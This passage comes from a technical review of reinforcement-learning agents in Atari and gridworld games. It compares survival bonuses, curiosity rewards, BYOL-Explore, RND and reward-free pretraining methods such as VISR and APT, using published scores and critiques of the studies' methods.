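| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, ideally after the red one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 91% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 0% | 65% | 85% | 97% |

In Empty, an agent that had learned nothing from the expert completed the task every time, because it received a constant negative reward and could end the episode only by reaching the goal. In Breakout, a constant positive reward has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to stay alive. In RedBlueDoors, the same negative reward never led to success, because the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which fails the task. Testing imitation only in Empty therefore cannot show whether the discriminator works.

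Episode lengths confirm the mechanism. Agents with positive rewards ran into the time limit in all five worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, episodes were similar in length with negative and neutral rewards. In GoToDoor, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than those with neutral rewards but succeeded less often, which suggests that some of them were leaving through the nearest door.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a pair of tests to detect these biases. An agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. The researchers tested three implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, and the third did the opposite.

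They also tested an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method that left the endings visible. It played like an expert in some runs and no better than random in others. All clips of equal length had the same true reward, so the method learned nothing from comparing them and kept its random initial reward predictions. An agent could look like an expert if those predictions happened to have the right sign.

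### Where survival and score part

A survival reward leads to a good score when the player cannot stay alive without doing the things that earn points. Several Atari games do not meet this condition.

Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so winning or losing a point brings the end closer, and a game lasts longest if a rally never finishes. Agents have learned to prolong rallies without being rewarded for survival. One of the curiosity-driven agents trained by Burda and colleagues played increasingly long episodes of Pong while its score stayed flat. When the researchers had two curiosity-driven agents play each other, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke down. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same exchange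 endlessly.

Even so, an endless rally in Pong would score 0, which counts as about 59% of human performance because random play loses by nearly 21 points and the human reference wins by 14.6. It is doubtful that a survival reward alone would get an agent that far. Pong has no lives, and for most of the game the end is many points away, so a single missed ball barely changes the agent's discounted return.

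Survival is more useful for telling weak players apart. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of AI models that take images and text as input, includes a version of Pong played to three points. Many models never score against the built-in opponent, so a tenth of the grade depends on how many steps a model lasts. Lasting longer means returning more balls among these players, though among strong players it can mean failing to win.

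In other games, the safest thing is to do nothing. In Tennis, for example, an agent can avoid risk by never serving. An active agent can also last a long time without scoring well. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their Bank Heist agent collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out, and ended with a poor score. Although that agent was trained on the score, its behavior shows that a long episode doesn't guarantee a high score.

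In some games, a player may do well to risk a life for a large enough reward, as in Demon Attack under a short time limit. This holds even though Roderick and colleagues find it hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would lose a life. An agent rewarded only for survival would never take that risk.

In River Raid, pursuing immediate points can shorten the game. The player flies a plane that needs fuel, and can either shoot a fuel container for points or collect it to keep flying. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents trained on the score do not recognise the container as something to collect, and soon die. A survival reward would encourage collecting it, at least when the tank is low enough that the agent does not heavily discount the danger of running out. The agent would give up the points for shooting the container but would have more time to earn others.

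In games that end by the clock, a survival reward has no effect. Freeway lasts a little over two minutes however the player moves, so the episode length T and the discounted survival return c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) are the same for every policy. A survival bonus therefore cannot lead an agent to hold the joystick up. Ice Hockey and Boxing also run on a clock, but a Boxing player can end the bout early with a knockout, which a survival bonus would slightly discourage.

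Atlantis and Enduro are harder to classify. Good agents never die in these games, but that does not show that an agent would learn to play well by trying to stay alive.

### Survival training across many games

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on survival alone across the Atari set, so the claim that survival can replace the score rests on selected games. In *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moazami and Doerschuk (2020) built an agent whose aim is to survive. It learns how dangerous each state is from the last few steps before an episode ends, predicts where each action will lead, and chooses the action with the least dangerous result. They use Pong to explain the idea, since the player's actions matter little while the ball is travelling away, but they tested the agent only on CartPole, a simple simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. The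 agent learned faster than several standard ones, but the reward in CartPole is the time the pole stays up, so the score already measures survival.

The closest thing to a broad test uses other games. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) compared AI systems on 200 games from a collection made up mostly of old console games. The consoles they name are from Nintendo and Sega. They trained five kinds of agent separately for survival and for each game's goals, such as points or completion. Two of these, PPO and DQN, learn directly from reward, while the other three learn to predict what will happen in the game. On both measures below, 0 is random play and 1 is the human level.

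| Agent | Game goals, trained for survival | Game goals, trained for goals | Survival time, trained for survival | Survival time, trained for goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| DQN | 0.497 | 0.445 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.298 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| V-JEPA2 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| GenieRedux | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.108 | 0.110 |

All five kinds did better at the game goals when they trained for survival. But this training barely changed how long the agents lived, and they remained at about an eighth of the human level or below. Longer lives therefore can't explain the better scores, which weakens the support for survival as a substitute. The averages may also depend heavily on a few games with extreme normalised scores. Because the comparison includes only random play, and not a control trained without reward, it doesn't show how much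 of the 0.588 came from training on survival and how much PPO would have scored anyway.

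## Curiosity with the score withheld

A constant reward can teach an agent to survive only if the agent knows when episodes end. In a study presented in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Burda and colleagues withheld both that information and the score, and trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games. Most of the agents still outscored random play, and a few played well. The implications for other Atari experiments depend on why these agents scored.

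### How the curiosity reward works

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, proposed this form of the reward and tested it in the shooting game Doom and in Super Mario Bros. The agent earns more when the next screen is harder to predict. Each step works as follows:

1. One neural network turns the current screen, x, into a list of numbers φ(x), called an embedding. In the Atari experiments the list has 512 numbers.
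2. A second network, f, takes this embedding and the agent's chosen action, a, and predicts the embedding of the next screen.
3. The game carries out the action, and the first network embeds the screen that actually follows, x′.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the two embeddings as its reward.

r = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the next screen's embedding is (0.5, 0.1), the reward is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The second network then trains on this step, so repeating the action in the same situation will usually produce a smaller reward. To keep getting rewards, the agent has to reach situations the network cannot yet predict.

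Burda and colleagues derive this formula from surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the surprisal is a constant times the squared error, plus another constant. They use only the squared error, which is never negative.

### Four ways to represent the screen

Pathak and colleagues describe an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. A good embedding would exclude the leaves.

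Burda and colleagues look for three properties in an embedding. It should be compact, so that prediction is manageable, and sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything important. It should also be stable, because the reward for the same event drifts if the embedding changes during training. They compared four options:

| Embedding | Where it comes from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
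| Pixels | The screen itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | A network with random weights that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to work out which action came between two successive screens | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to compress the screen so that another network can reconstruct it | Yes | Yes | No |

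The inverse-dynamics network does not need to represent the leaves, because they carry no information about the agent's action. For the same reason, it may fail to represent important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

A first comparison covered eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Predicting pixels worked badly in all of them, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The autoencoder did no better than random features or inverse dynamics, and its training was less stable. Random features worked about as well as learned ones in many games, which Burda and colleagues attribute to the stability of random features and the visual simplicity of Atari games. Learned features had an advantage when an agent moved to a new Mario level with a different colour scheme, where the random features did not transfer.

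### The experiment

The full study covered 54 environments: the 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents learned with PPO from the last four frames, given as small greyscale images. Each agent played 128 copies of its game in parallel, and most results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The study tested only random features and inverse dynamics on all 48 Atari games.

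The researchers used neither the score nor the end-of-episode signal in training. In their words, death is "just another transition to the agent".

Curiosity rewards shrink as the predictor improves, so the rewards the agent learns from keep changing during training. To compensate, the researchers divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the discounted returns varied. This rescales the rewards but leaves them positive.

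### How many games the agents learned

Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

The paper's appendix gives lower figures, about 71% and 67%, for agents that beat random play "for the majority of the training process". The difference is about two games out of 48 for each kind of agent. The main text does not specify when in training it makes the comparison. An agent that starts badly and overtakes random play late could count towards the main text's figures but not the appendix's, which would explain the gap.

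Either way, the result is unlikely to be luck. An agent no better than random play would outscore it in about half the games, or 24. The inverse-dynamics agents did so in 36 on the first count and 34 on the second. But outscoring random play is a low standard, and these percentages don't measure how far the agents exceeded it.

A later study gives a better idea of the margin. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Temporal Inconsistency in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the 2017 curiosity reward alone in 21 Atari games, for 200 million frames each. The agents beat random play in 16 games, or 76%, which is almost the same share as in the 2018 study. They beat the human reference in only four: Breakout, Gopher, James Bond and Up 'n Down. Without Demon Attack, whose reference scores contain a misprint, the median is about 14% on the human-normalised scale.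 (Gao and colleagues do not mention hiding the endings, so their agents may have had extra help.)

The published mean for this method is much higher, at 77%, but Breakout alone contributes 43 of those percentage points. A misprint in the Demon Attack baselines contributes another seven. It lists random play at 107,805 points and the human player at 35,829, so the curious agent's 31 points count as 150% of human performance.

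Trivial policies are a harder baseline to beat than random play. The table compares the scores from Gao and colleagues with the best trivial scores from the original Atari benchmark. Small differences mean little because the two studies used different test conditions.

| Game | Best trivial policy | Curious agent | Human | Curious agent, human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 264.2 | 30.5 | 911% |
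| Pong | −20.8 | −9.1 | 14.6 | 33% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 578 | 4,226.9 | 22,736.3 | 18% |
| Seaquest | 451 | 471.9 | 42,054.7 | 1% |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 0 | 29.6 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 1,947 | −500 | 69,571.3 | −1% |

In Seaquest the curious agent scored seven times as much as random play but barely beat a policy that ignores the screen. In Freeway it never learned to hold the joystick up. Centipede may be a similar case. *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021) reports that a later curiosity method scored about the same as random play in that game. A nearly fixed action scores several times higher. In Breakout, Pong and Kung-Fu Master, however, no trivial policy comes close to the curious agent's score.

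### Why curiosity works in Breakout

One of the two incentives that Burda and colleagues describe in Breakout comes from the bricks. The more bricks the ball removes, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes. Complicated patterns are rarer in the agent's experience and harder to predict, so they earn a larger reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a later account by two of the same researchers, describes spikes in the reward when the agent meets a new arrangement of bricks early in training, and another hours later when it first clears the wall.

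The second incentive is to avoid losing the game. When the agent loses its last life, the full wall returns, which it has seen at the start of every game. The predictor already predicts this wall accurately, so the agent gets very little curiosity reward for seeing it again. An agent that stays alive can keep seeing less familiar patterns.

Unlike a constant survival reward, curiosity also gives the agent a reason to launch the ball. Waiting earns it almost no reward, since a screen that never changes is easy to predict.

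Pathak and colleagues had seen the same thing in Super Mario Bros. Their agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, killing and dodging enemies on the way, with no reward for doing so. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being novel. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Agents*, rewarded agents for failing to predict a game's sound effects, and report that the agents learned to avoid dying. The sound of death may occur so often early in training that the predictor soon learns it, so dying earns little reward. Gan and colleagues based this explanation on watching the agents play and did not test it separately.

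### Games where curiosity does not pay

The curious Pong agents prolonged their rallies rather than trying to win, because the curiosity reward does not favour winning a point over losing it.

Curious agents did worse on Atlantis and Ice Hockey, at times scoring below random play. Burda and colleagues say this can happen because the score has little to do with what the agent explores or because the agent explores inefficiently, but they don't say which reason applies to which game.

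Curiosity can also make play worse as training goes on. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the 2017 curiosity reward in Tetris and in two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs. In Tetris, the agents created increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their results got worse. In Doom, they took more damage over training. Agents given the opposite reward, which increased when the screen resembled earlier ones in the same episode, learned to dodge the fireballs and played Tetris almost perfectly.

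Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a game changes without skilled play. In a stable game, little changes, so an agent has to play well to see anything new. In an unstable game, new and disruptive events happen anyway. In Tetris, for example, the board fills up in ever-changing ways unless a good player keeps it tidy.

To measure stability, they compared how much a game's states varied under random play, under an agent that seeks novelty and under one that avoids it. By this measure, Berzerk and Gravitar were stable, while Assault and Space Invaders were unstable. The curious agent that Gao and colleagues trained scored only 99 points in Assault, compared with 222 for random play. But another novelty-seeking method in their comparison beat random play there, so instability alone does not determine the outcome.

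### Good game design or longer survival

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because game designers, who want to keep players interested, reward progress with new sights and challenges. If points also mark progress, an agent that looks for novelty will collect points on the way.

Super Mario Bros. fits this explanation best. The player scores by advancing, and each new area is unpredictable the first time. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curiosity-driven agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Survival cannot explain this progress, because advancing does little to keep the agent alive.

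Bowling also supports the design explanation. According to OpenAI, the curious agent played better than agents trained on the clipped score, probably because the scoreboard flashes after a strike and the flashing is hard to predict. The designers added the flashing to please players, and it happened to reward the agent too. Survival plays no role here either, since a game of bowling has a fixed number of turns. The comparison makes curiosity look slightly better than it is, because a clipped reward does not distinguish a strike from a single pin.

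Alternatively, curious agents may score mainly because they live longer. Curiosity would still keep them alive, but the points would come from the extra playing time, not from any link between novelty and score. This matters for experiments with noisy rewards, because any reward that happens to favour survival could then produce similar scores.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) provide the most useful data for comparing the two explanations. They ran the released curiosity code with sticky actions in three games, for 100 million frames each, and calculated the average points per step over all of training. An agent that lived longer but scored at the same rate would show no improvement on this measure.

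| Reward used in training | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.0071 | 0.1546 | 0.0003 |
| Curiosity only | 0.0695 | 0.1789 | 0.0000 |
| Score only | 0.0576 | 0.7638 | 0.0003 |
| Curiosity and score | 0.1302 | 1.7379 | 1.0620 |

In Seaquest, Matusch and colleagues found that the curious agent earned points only 16% faster than random play, while Gao and colleagues found that it scored about seven times as much per game. If both figures applied to the same agent, its games would be about six times as long as random ones, and most of its extra points would come from surviving longer. The comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues trained for twice as long and Matusch and colleagues averaged over early training as well as late.

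In Breakout, the curious agent scored almost ten times as fast as random play, but this doesn't favour either explanation, because returning the ball keeps the agent alive, breaks bricks and produces new patterns for it to see.

Matusch and colleagues also measured the variety of screens each agent saw and how closely it correlated with reward across seven agents. The correlation was 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. With so few agents these figures are only suggestive, but the pattern in the individual agents is clear enough. In Breakout, the agent trained on the score saw almost as much variety as the curious agent. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the score saw hardly more variety than an agent playing at random, although it scored five times as fast. Good play therefore brings variety in Breakout but not necessarily in Seaquest, which counts against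 design as a general explanation.

Survival does not explain all the results either. The Pong agents played longer games without winning more points. Freeway and Ice Hockey games last a fixed time, so a curious agent could not gain by surviving longer, and it did badly in both. Atlantis fits neither explanation well, because an agent that had learned to survive there should have scored far above random play.

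Curious agents seem to score well for different reasons in different games: novelty in Mario, a flashing scoreboard in Bowling, mostly survival in Seaquest, and a mixture that can't be separated in Breakout. Burda and colleagues compared their agents only with random play. A direct test would train a second set of agents on a survival bonus alone, with the endings visible, and compare them with the curious agents game by game.

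The table also shows roughly how much the score adds. Adding it to the curiosity reward nearly doubled the rate of scoring in Breakout and raised it almost tenfold in Seaquest. In Montezuma's Revenge, curiosity alone earned practically nothing, and the combination earned about one point per step. A good result in Breakout is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent has used the score reward than a good result in Seaquest. The score-only agent used different code, so its lower rate in Breakout is weak evidence that curiosity is the better training signal.

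### What hiding the endings rules out

A curiosity reward based on squared error is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus if the agent knows when episodes end. Hiding the endings from the agent removes this bonus. Burda and colleagues criticise earlier experiments without extrinsic reward for overlooking the problem.

Hiding game endings from the agent does not remove every reason to survive, because the agent still sees the game restart on screens that give little reward. Suppose an agent in the middle of a game earns 1 per step, while the familiar opening earns 0.2 per step for 100 steps before the reward returns to 1. With γ = 0.99, dying lowers the agent's return by 0.8 × 63.4, or about 51, out of a possible 100. With visible endings, dying would lower it by all 100, so hiding them halves the penalty in this example. The penalty would vanish only if the opening were as hard to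 predict as the rest of the game.

The design therefore rules out the explanation that the agents learned from the end-of-episode signal. They may still have scored because they survived, since they could learn to survive from the screens alone. How plausible this is depends on the game. In Breakout, losing one of the first four lives leaves the bricks as they are, and only losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. Until the last life, the agent's incentive to return the ball must come mainly from the changing bricks and the ball's movement.

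Early in training, the restart also doesn't discourage dying, because the predictor hasn't yet learned the opening. The agent then loses little by dying, and may even gain reward if something unpredictable happens on the way.

### The attraction of randomness

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get a large reward either by finding something new or by observing a random outcome. If the next embedding varies randomly around an average, the best prediction is that average, which still leaves an expected squared error equal to the variance. More training cannot reduce this error, so a source of randomness can keep rewarding the agent after everything else in the environment has become familiar.

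This is called the noisy-television problem, after the example of an agent watching a screen of white noise. Inverse dynamics was meant to solve it. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view in Doom with white noise, their agent still reached its goal, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled. The noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, so the embedding could leave it out.

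Burda and colleagues defeated this protection by placing a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The picture now depended partly on what the agent did, so the embedding was likely to include it. The agents in this test received a reward for reaching the far end of the maze as well as the curiosity reward. With the television present, they learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

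The researchers did not notice this problem in the games, where few events are truly random. But the flashing scoreboard in Bowling attracted the agent in a similar way, which happened to raise its score. Sticky actions can also introduce the problem into any game, because the agent cannot predict whether its next action will take effect. According to OpenAI, sticky actions made moving between rooms in Montezuma's Revenge unpredictable.

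To check their method, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward in Doom with random numbers drawn from several distributions. None of those agents reached the goal, whereas the curious ones did, so the curiosity reward must carry information that noise does not. The test is weaker evidence about Breakout, because the Doom episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. Any survival bonus in the noise would have discouraged the agent from reaching the goal in Doom, but could have helped it play Breakout.

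## Later agents trained without game reward

Since the 48-game curiosity study of 2018, researchers have proposed many other intrinsic rewards. Some greatly raised the scores that agents trained without game reward reach in particular games, including a few of the hardest, but the number of games these agents play at human level has hardly grown.

In *Nuclear Norm Maximization Based Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared three intrinsic rewards on the usual 57 games. Agents trained with the 2017 curiosity reward averaged 54% on the human-normalised scale and beat the human reference in eight games. Agents rewarded for disagreement among several prediction networks averaged 52% and also beat the reference in eight games. Agents trained with the paper's own reward averaged 86% and beat it in nine.

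This reward takes several embeddings, makes them the columns of an m × n matrix Z, and grows when they point in different directions:

r = ‖Z‖\* / (‖Z‖F × √max(m, n))

Here ‖Z‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values and ‖Z‖F is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all the columns are identical, only one singular value is above zero and the ratio ‖Z‖\*/‖Z‖F is 1. If the matrix has d equal singular values, the ratio is √d.

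On a subset of 26 games the average was 109%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to human level, although their agent scored below the human player in most of them. Breakout alone accounted for about 22 of those percentage points. The agent scored 164 there, slightly below the 175.5 achieved with the 2017 reward.

*Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks to match the output of a third, whose weights slowly follow the average of the first two networks' weights. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the first two networks' outputs, which is large for screens on which training has not yet brought those outputs together. The method did better on average than three earlier ones in the games below, but the scores without game reward were still low.

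| Game | Random | Human | Curiosity only | Curiosity and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 492 | 2,589 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 739 | 10,760 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 602 | 2,752 |

Without the score, the agent reached 4% of human performance in Alien, 23% in Kangaroo and 4% in Ms. Pac-Man. Agents trained with the score reached 34%, 359% and 37%, but they also trained for twice as long.

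### BYOL-Explore on the hardest exploration games

The largest gains came from BYOL-Explore, which Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, tested on ten Atari games known for sparse or hard-to-reach rewards. Like the 2017 method, it rewards the agent for reaching screens that are hard to predict, but it learns its embedding differently:

1. One network embeds each screen, and a second network with a memory summarises the screens and actions so far.
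2. From this summary and the agent's next actions, the system predicts the embeddings of up to eight future screens.
3. A slowly changing copy of the first network embeds those screens when they arrive. After each training step, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current network.
4. The prediction error is the squared distance between the two embeddings, after scaling both to length 1.
5. The reward for reaching a screen is the sum of the errors in all earlier predictions of it, divided by a running estimate of how much the rewards vary. Rewards below the average become zero.

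The same error trains the networks and rewards the agent. The slowly changing copy was essential. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a fixed random network in agents that also received the game score, the average score, with each game capped at 100%, fell from 94% to 7%. In the 2018 study, by contrast, random features had worked about as well as learned ones in many games.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dungeon full of traps and locked doors. BYOL-Explore, trained on curiosity alone, visited more than 20 rooms on average. The best published result for an earlier method, random network distillation (RND), was 17 rooms. In RND, one network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, and the agent receives a larger reward on screens where the reproduction is still inaccurate.

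The RND agent's curiosity reward continued across games, so it lost little by dying and could take risks, whereas BYOL-Explore's stopped when the game ended. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Guo and colleagues used, an agent that expects a steady reward of r per step loses 1,000r by dying. This makes exploring dangerous rooms less attractive, so they consider their setting harder. When their version of RND also stopped receiving reward at the end of a game, it visited fewer rooms than the published 17, but it matched that number once they gave its policy a memory. BYOL-Explore's policy has a memory too, so the gain from its curiosity reward is probably about three rooms.

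In other games, visible endings can make things easier, because BYOL-Explore's reward is never negative and so includes a survival bonus.

The table gives the scores of three versions of the agent alongside the human reference.

| Game | Human | Curiosity only | Score only | Curiosity and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 18,253 | 124,524 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 12.9 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
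| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 13,541 | 17,015 |
| H.E.R.O. | 30,826 | 22,079 | 37,236 | 153,124 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 160 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 1,499 | 0 | 25,176 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 5,705 | 33,131 |
| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 91,921 | 358,270 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 8,148 | 11,060 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 671 | 1,980 |

Curiosity alone beat the human reference in Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Q\*bert it also beat an agent trained on the score alone. An agent in the first two of these games hardly ever finds a reward by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from until something else has taken it to the right places. (Pitfall! has since fallen to a related approach. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*,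 describe an agent that estimates how often it has seen similar screens over thousands of games, and it was the first to reach the end of Pitfall!.)

The most surprising result is on Q\*bert, where BYOL-Explore scored 200,081 points, the RND agent 12,233, and the agent trained on the 2017 curiosity reward only 1,062. All three rewards are never negative, so a survival bonus can't explain why BYOL-Explore scored so much higher. Whether an agent can score well without a game's reward evidently depends on the method as well as the game.

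Without game reward, agents trained with the 2017 reward scored higher than BYOL-Explore in Freeway (15.7) and Gravitar (1,040), and RND scored higher than BYOL-Explore in Venture (400). In Freeway, all three scored below the 22.5 points that a nearly fixed action earns.

These figures probably make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because each is the highest average the agent reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires the game score. An agent that isn't trained to score points may score well for a while and then change its behavior, and the maximum reflects only the high-scoring period. This may partly explain why RND without game reward scored 1,442 in Alien here but 206, less than random play, in the tests by Gao and colleagues, who report the score at the end of training.

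BYOL-Explore's success in Montezuma's Revenge also depends on the game being nearly deterministic. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that with sticky actions, the agent stopped making progress almost at once when it trained on curiosity alone, another case of the noisy-television problem. A modified version, which excludes the unpredictable part of each outcome from the reward, explored most of the rooms even with sticky actions, and it did as well as the original when they were turned off.

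RND avoids this problem because it does not predict what happens next. In the data that Matusch and colleagues collected with sticky actions, an RND agent without game reward earned 0.2163 points per step in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained with the 2017 reward had earned nothing. In Breakout, the RND agent scored 11 times as fast as random play. In Seaquest, it earned 0.1424 points per step, slightly less than random play's 0.1546.

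### A survival bonus on 57 games

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on all 57 Atari games with a small constant reward per step and the endings visible, to test whether agents without game reward merely learn not to die. This broad test of survival training is a baseline in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, a paper on another subject.

The agent did better than random play in 28 games, about half, which is no more than chance would produce. Its median score was 0.3% of human performance, but its mean was 41%, and it reached human level in eight games. Survival training therefore seems to work very well in a few games and hardly at all in most.

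Hansen and colleagues also give figures for the curiosity agents of Burda and colleagues on 47 games, which allows a rough comparison:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Better than random | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus, endings visible | 0.7% | 58% | 26 of 47 | 8 |
| Curiosity, inverse-dynamics features | 8.5% | 25% | 34 of 47 | 5 |
| Curiosity, random features | 7.3% | 29% | 36 of 47 | 6 |

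Agents trained with curiosity beat random play in more games than agents trained with a survival bonus, so curiosity must teach agents something besides staying alive. But high scores were at least as common with the survival bonus, which fits the survival explanation for games such as Breakout.

The comparison is imperfect because the survival agent used a different learning algorithm and every game stopped after five minutes, which limits how much an agent can gain by living longer. The summary figures also do not show which eight games had human-level scores, and some of those scores may have come without real play, as when an agent never serves in Tennis.

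*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) also measured game scores in Atari and Doom for agents trained only on intrinsic reward. It notes that these games reward staying alive and shooting enemies, and that earlier researchers had predicted high scores both for agents that seek surprise and for agents that avoid it. Both predictions could be right if each kind of agent has its own reason to survive.

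### Pretraining without reward

Some researchers let an agent play for a long period without the score, then for a short period with it. Published results usually describe the agent after the second period, so they overstate what it could do without reward.

Hansen and colleagues' method, VISR, teaches an agent many recognisable ways of playing. Every 40 steps, the agent receives a random list of five numbers, w. A network turns each screen s into five features, φ(s), and the agent's reward is the product φ(s)·w. The network learns to infer w from the screens the agent visits, so different values of w come to correspond to different behaviours. The agent also learns ψ, the discounted sum of the features it expects after each action. The value of an action under any w is then ψ·w.

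When the score becomes available, VISR uses linear regression to find the w that makes φ(s)·w best match the observed rewards. No network needs retraining. The score only determines the five numbers in w, which select one of the behaviours the agent has already learned.

Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, used a simpler reward in a method called APT. The agent earns more when the embedding z of a screen is far from its k nearest neighbours among stored screens:

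r = log(1 + average distance to the k nearest neighbours)

The reward is 0 for a screen identical to its neighbours and log 2, or about 0.69, for one whose average distance from them is 1. After pretraining, APT fine-tunes all its networks using the game score.

Both agents played 250 million steps without reward and 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) with it. The table compares them with two agents that trained on the score from the start, on all 57 games.

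| Agent | Steps with score | Median | Mean | Better than random | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISR, before reward | 0 | 3.8% | 50% | 40 | 7 |
| VISR, after reward | 100,000 | 9.0% | 109% | 44 | 12 |
| APT, after reward | 100,000 | 33.4% | 48% | not reported | 12 |
| DQN, no pretraining | 10 million | 8.6% | 28% | 48 | 7 |
| N-step Q-learning, no pretraining | 10 million | 6.8% | 29% | 43 | 5 |

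Before it received any reward, VISR had reached human level in as many games as DQN had after ten million steps of training on the game score. The reward then doubled VISR's mean score and raised the number of games at human level by five. These gains came from choosing behaviour well, because the best of 50 random values of w gave a mean score of only 64%.

Hansen and colleagues adapted DIAYN, an older method for learning distinct behaviours, but its play stayed close to random before it received any reward. The version with five behaviours had a median score of 0.3%, and the version with 50 beat random play in only nine games.

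Liu and Abbeel report how APT scored before it trained on game reward in only one game, Ms. Pac-Man, after a shorter pretraining run of five million steps. APT scored 687 points, or 6% of human performance. An agent trained to stay alive scored 364, barely more than the 307 from random play, and visited only about 1/27 as many distinct game states as APT.

After pretraining and then 100,000 steps with the game score as reward, APT scored 2,827 points in Ms. Pac-Man. DrQ, the same basic algorithm without pretraining, scored 961. When Liu and Abbeel kept APT's pretrained image network but reset the layers that choose and value actions, it scored 1,725. So in this game pretraining helped partly by teaching the agent to interpret the screen and partly by teaching it useful behaviour.

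Pretraining lowered scores in other games. Breakout fell from 16.1 points to 10.9, and Asterix from 604 to 186, which is below random play. The Breakout result is odd because curious agents score well over 100 there without seeing any reward. Liu and Abbeel find their method weaker in games with frequent rewards, and suspect that the intrinsic and game rewards differ too much in size for a short second phase to correct. This may explain the Breakout result.

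APT's best-known success may be a misprint. The printed score for Q\*bert is 17,671, above the human reference. But Liu and Abbeel write that resetting the final layers hurt in four of five games, while their printed scores show that it hurt in all five. In Q\*bert they mark the lower number, 2,138, as the better one. A misplaced decimal point, with 1,767 as the true score, would explain both oddities and remove one game from the human-level count. (That count is itself inconsistent, at 12 in the abstract and 15 in the main text.)

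Better learning algorithms can also match the benefit of pretraining. On the 26-game subset, APT had a median score of 47.5% and a mean of 70%. SPR, an agent with the same 100,000 steps of reward but no pretraining, had a median of 41.5% and a mean of 70%.

### Intrinsic objectives, score and human play

Training a new agent for every intrinsic reward is slow. Matusch and colleagues instead recorded how seven agents played, then calculated how well each had done by three intrinsic measures. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the score. The other four used the 2017 curiosity reward or RND, each with and without the score.

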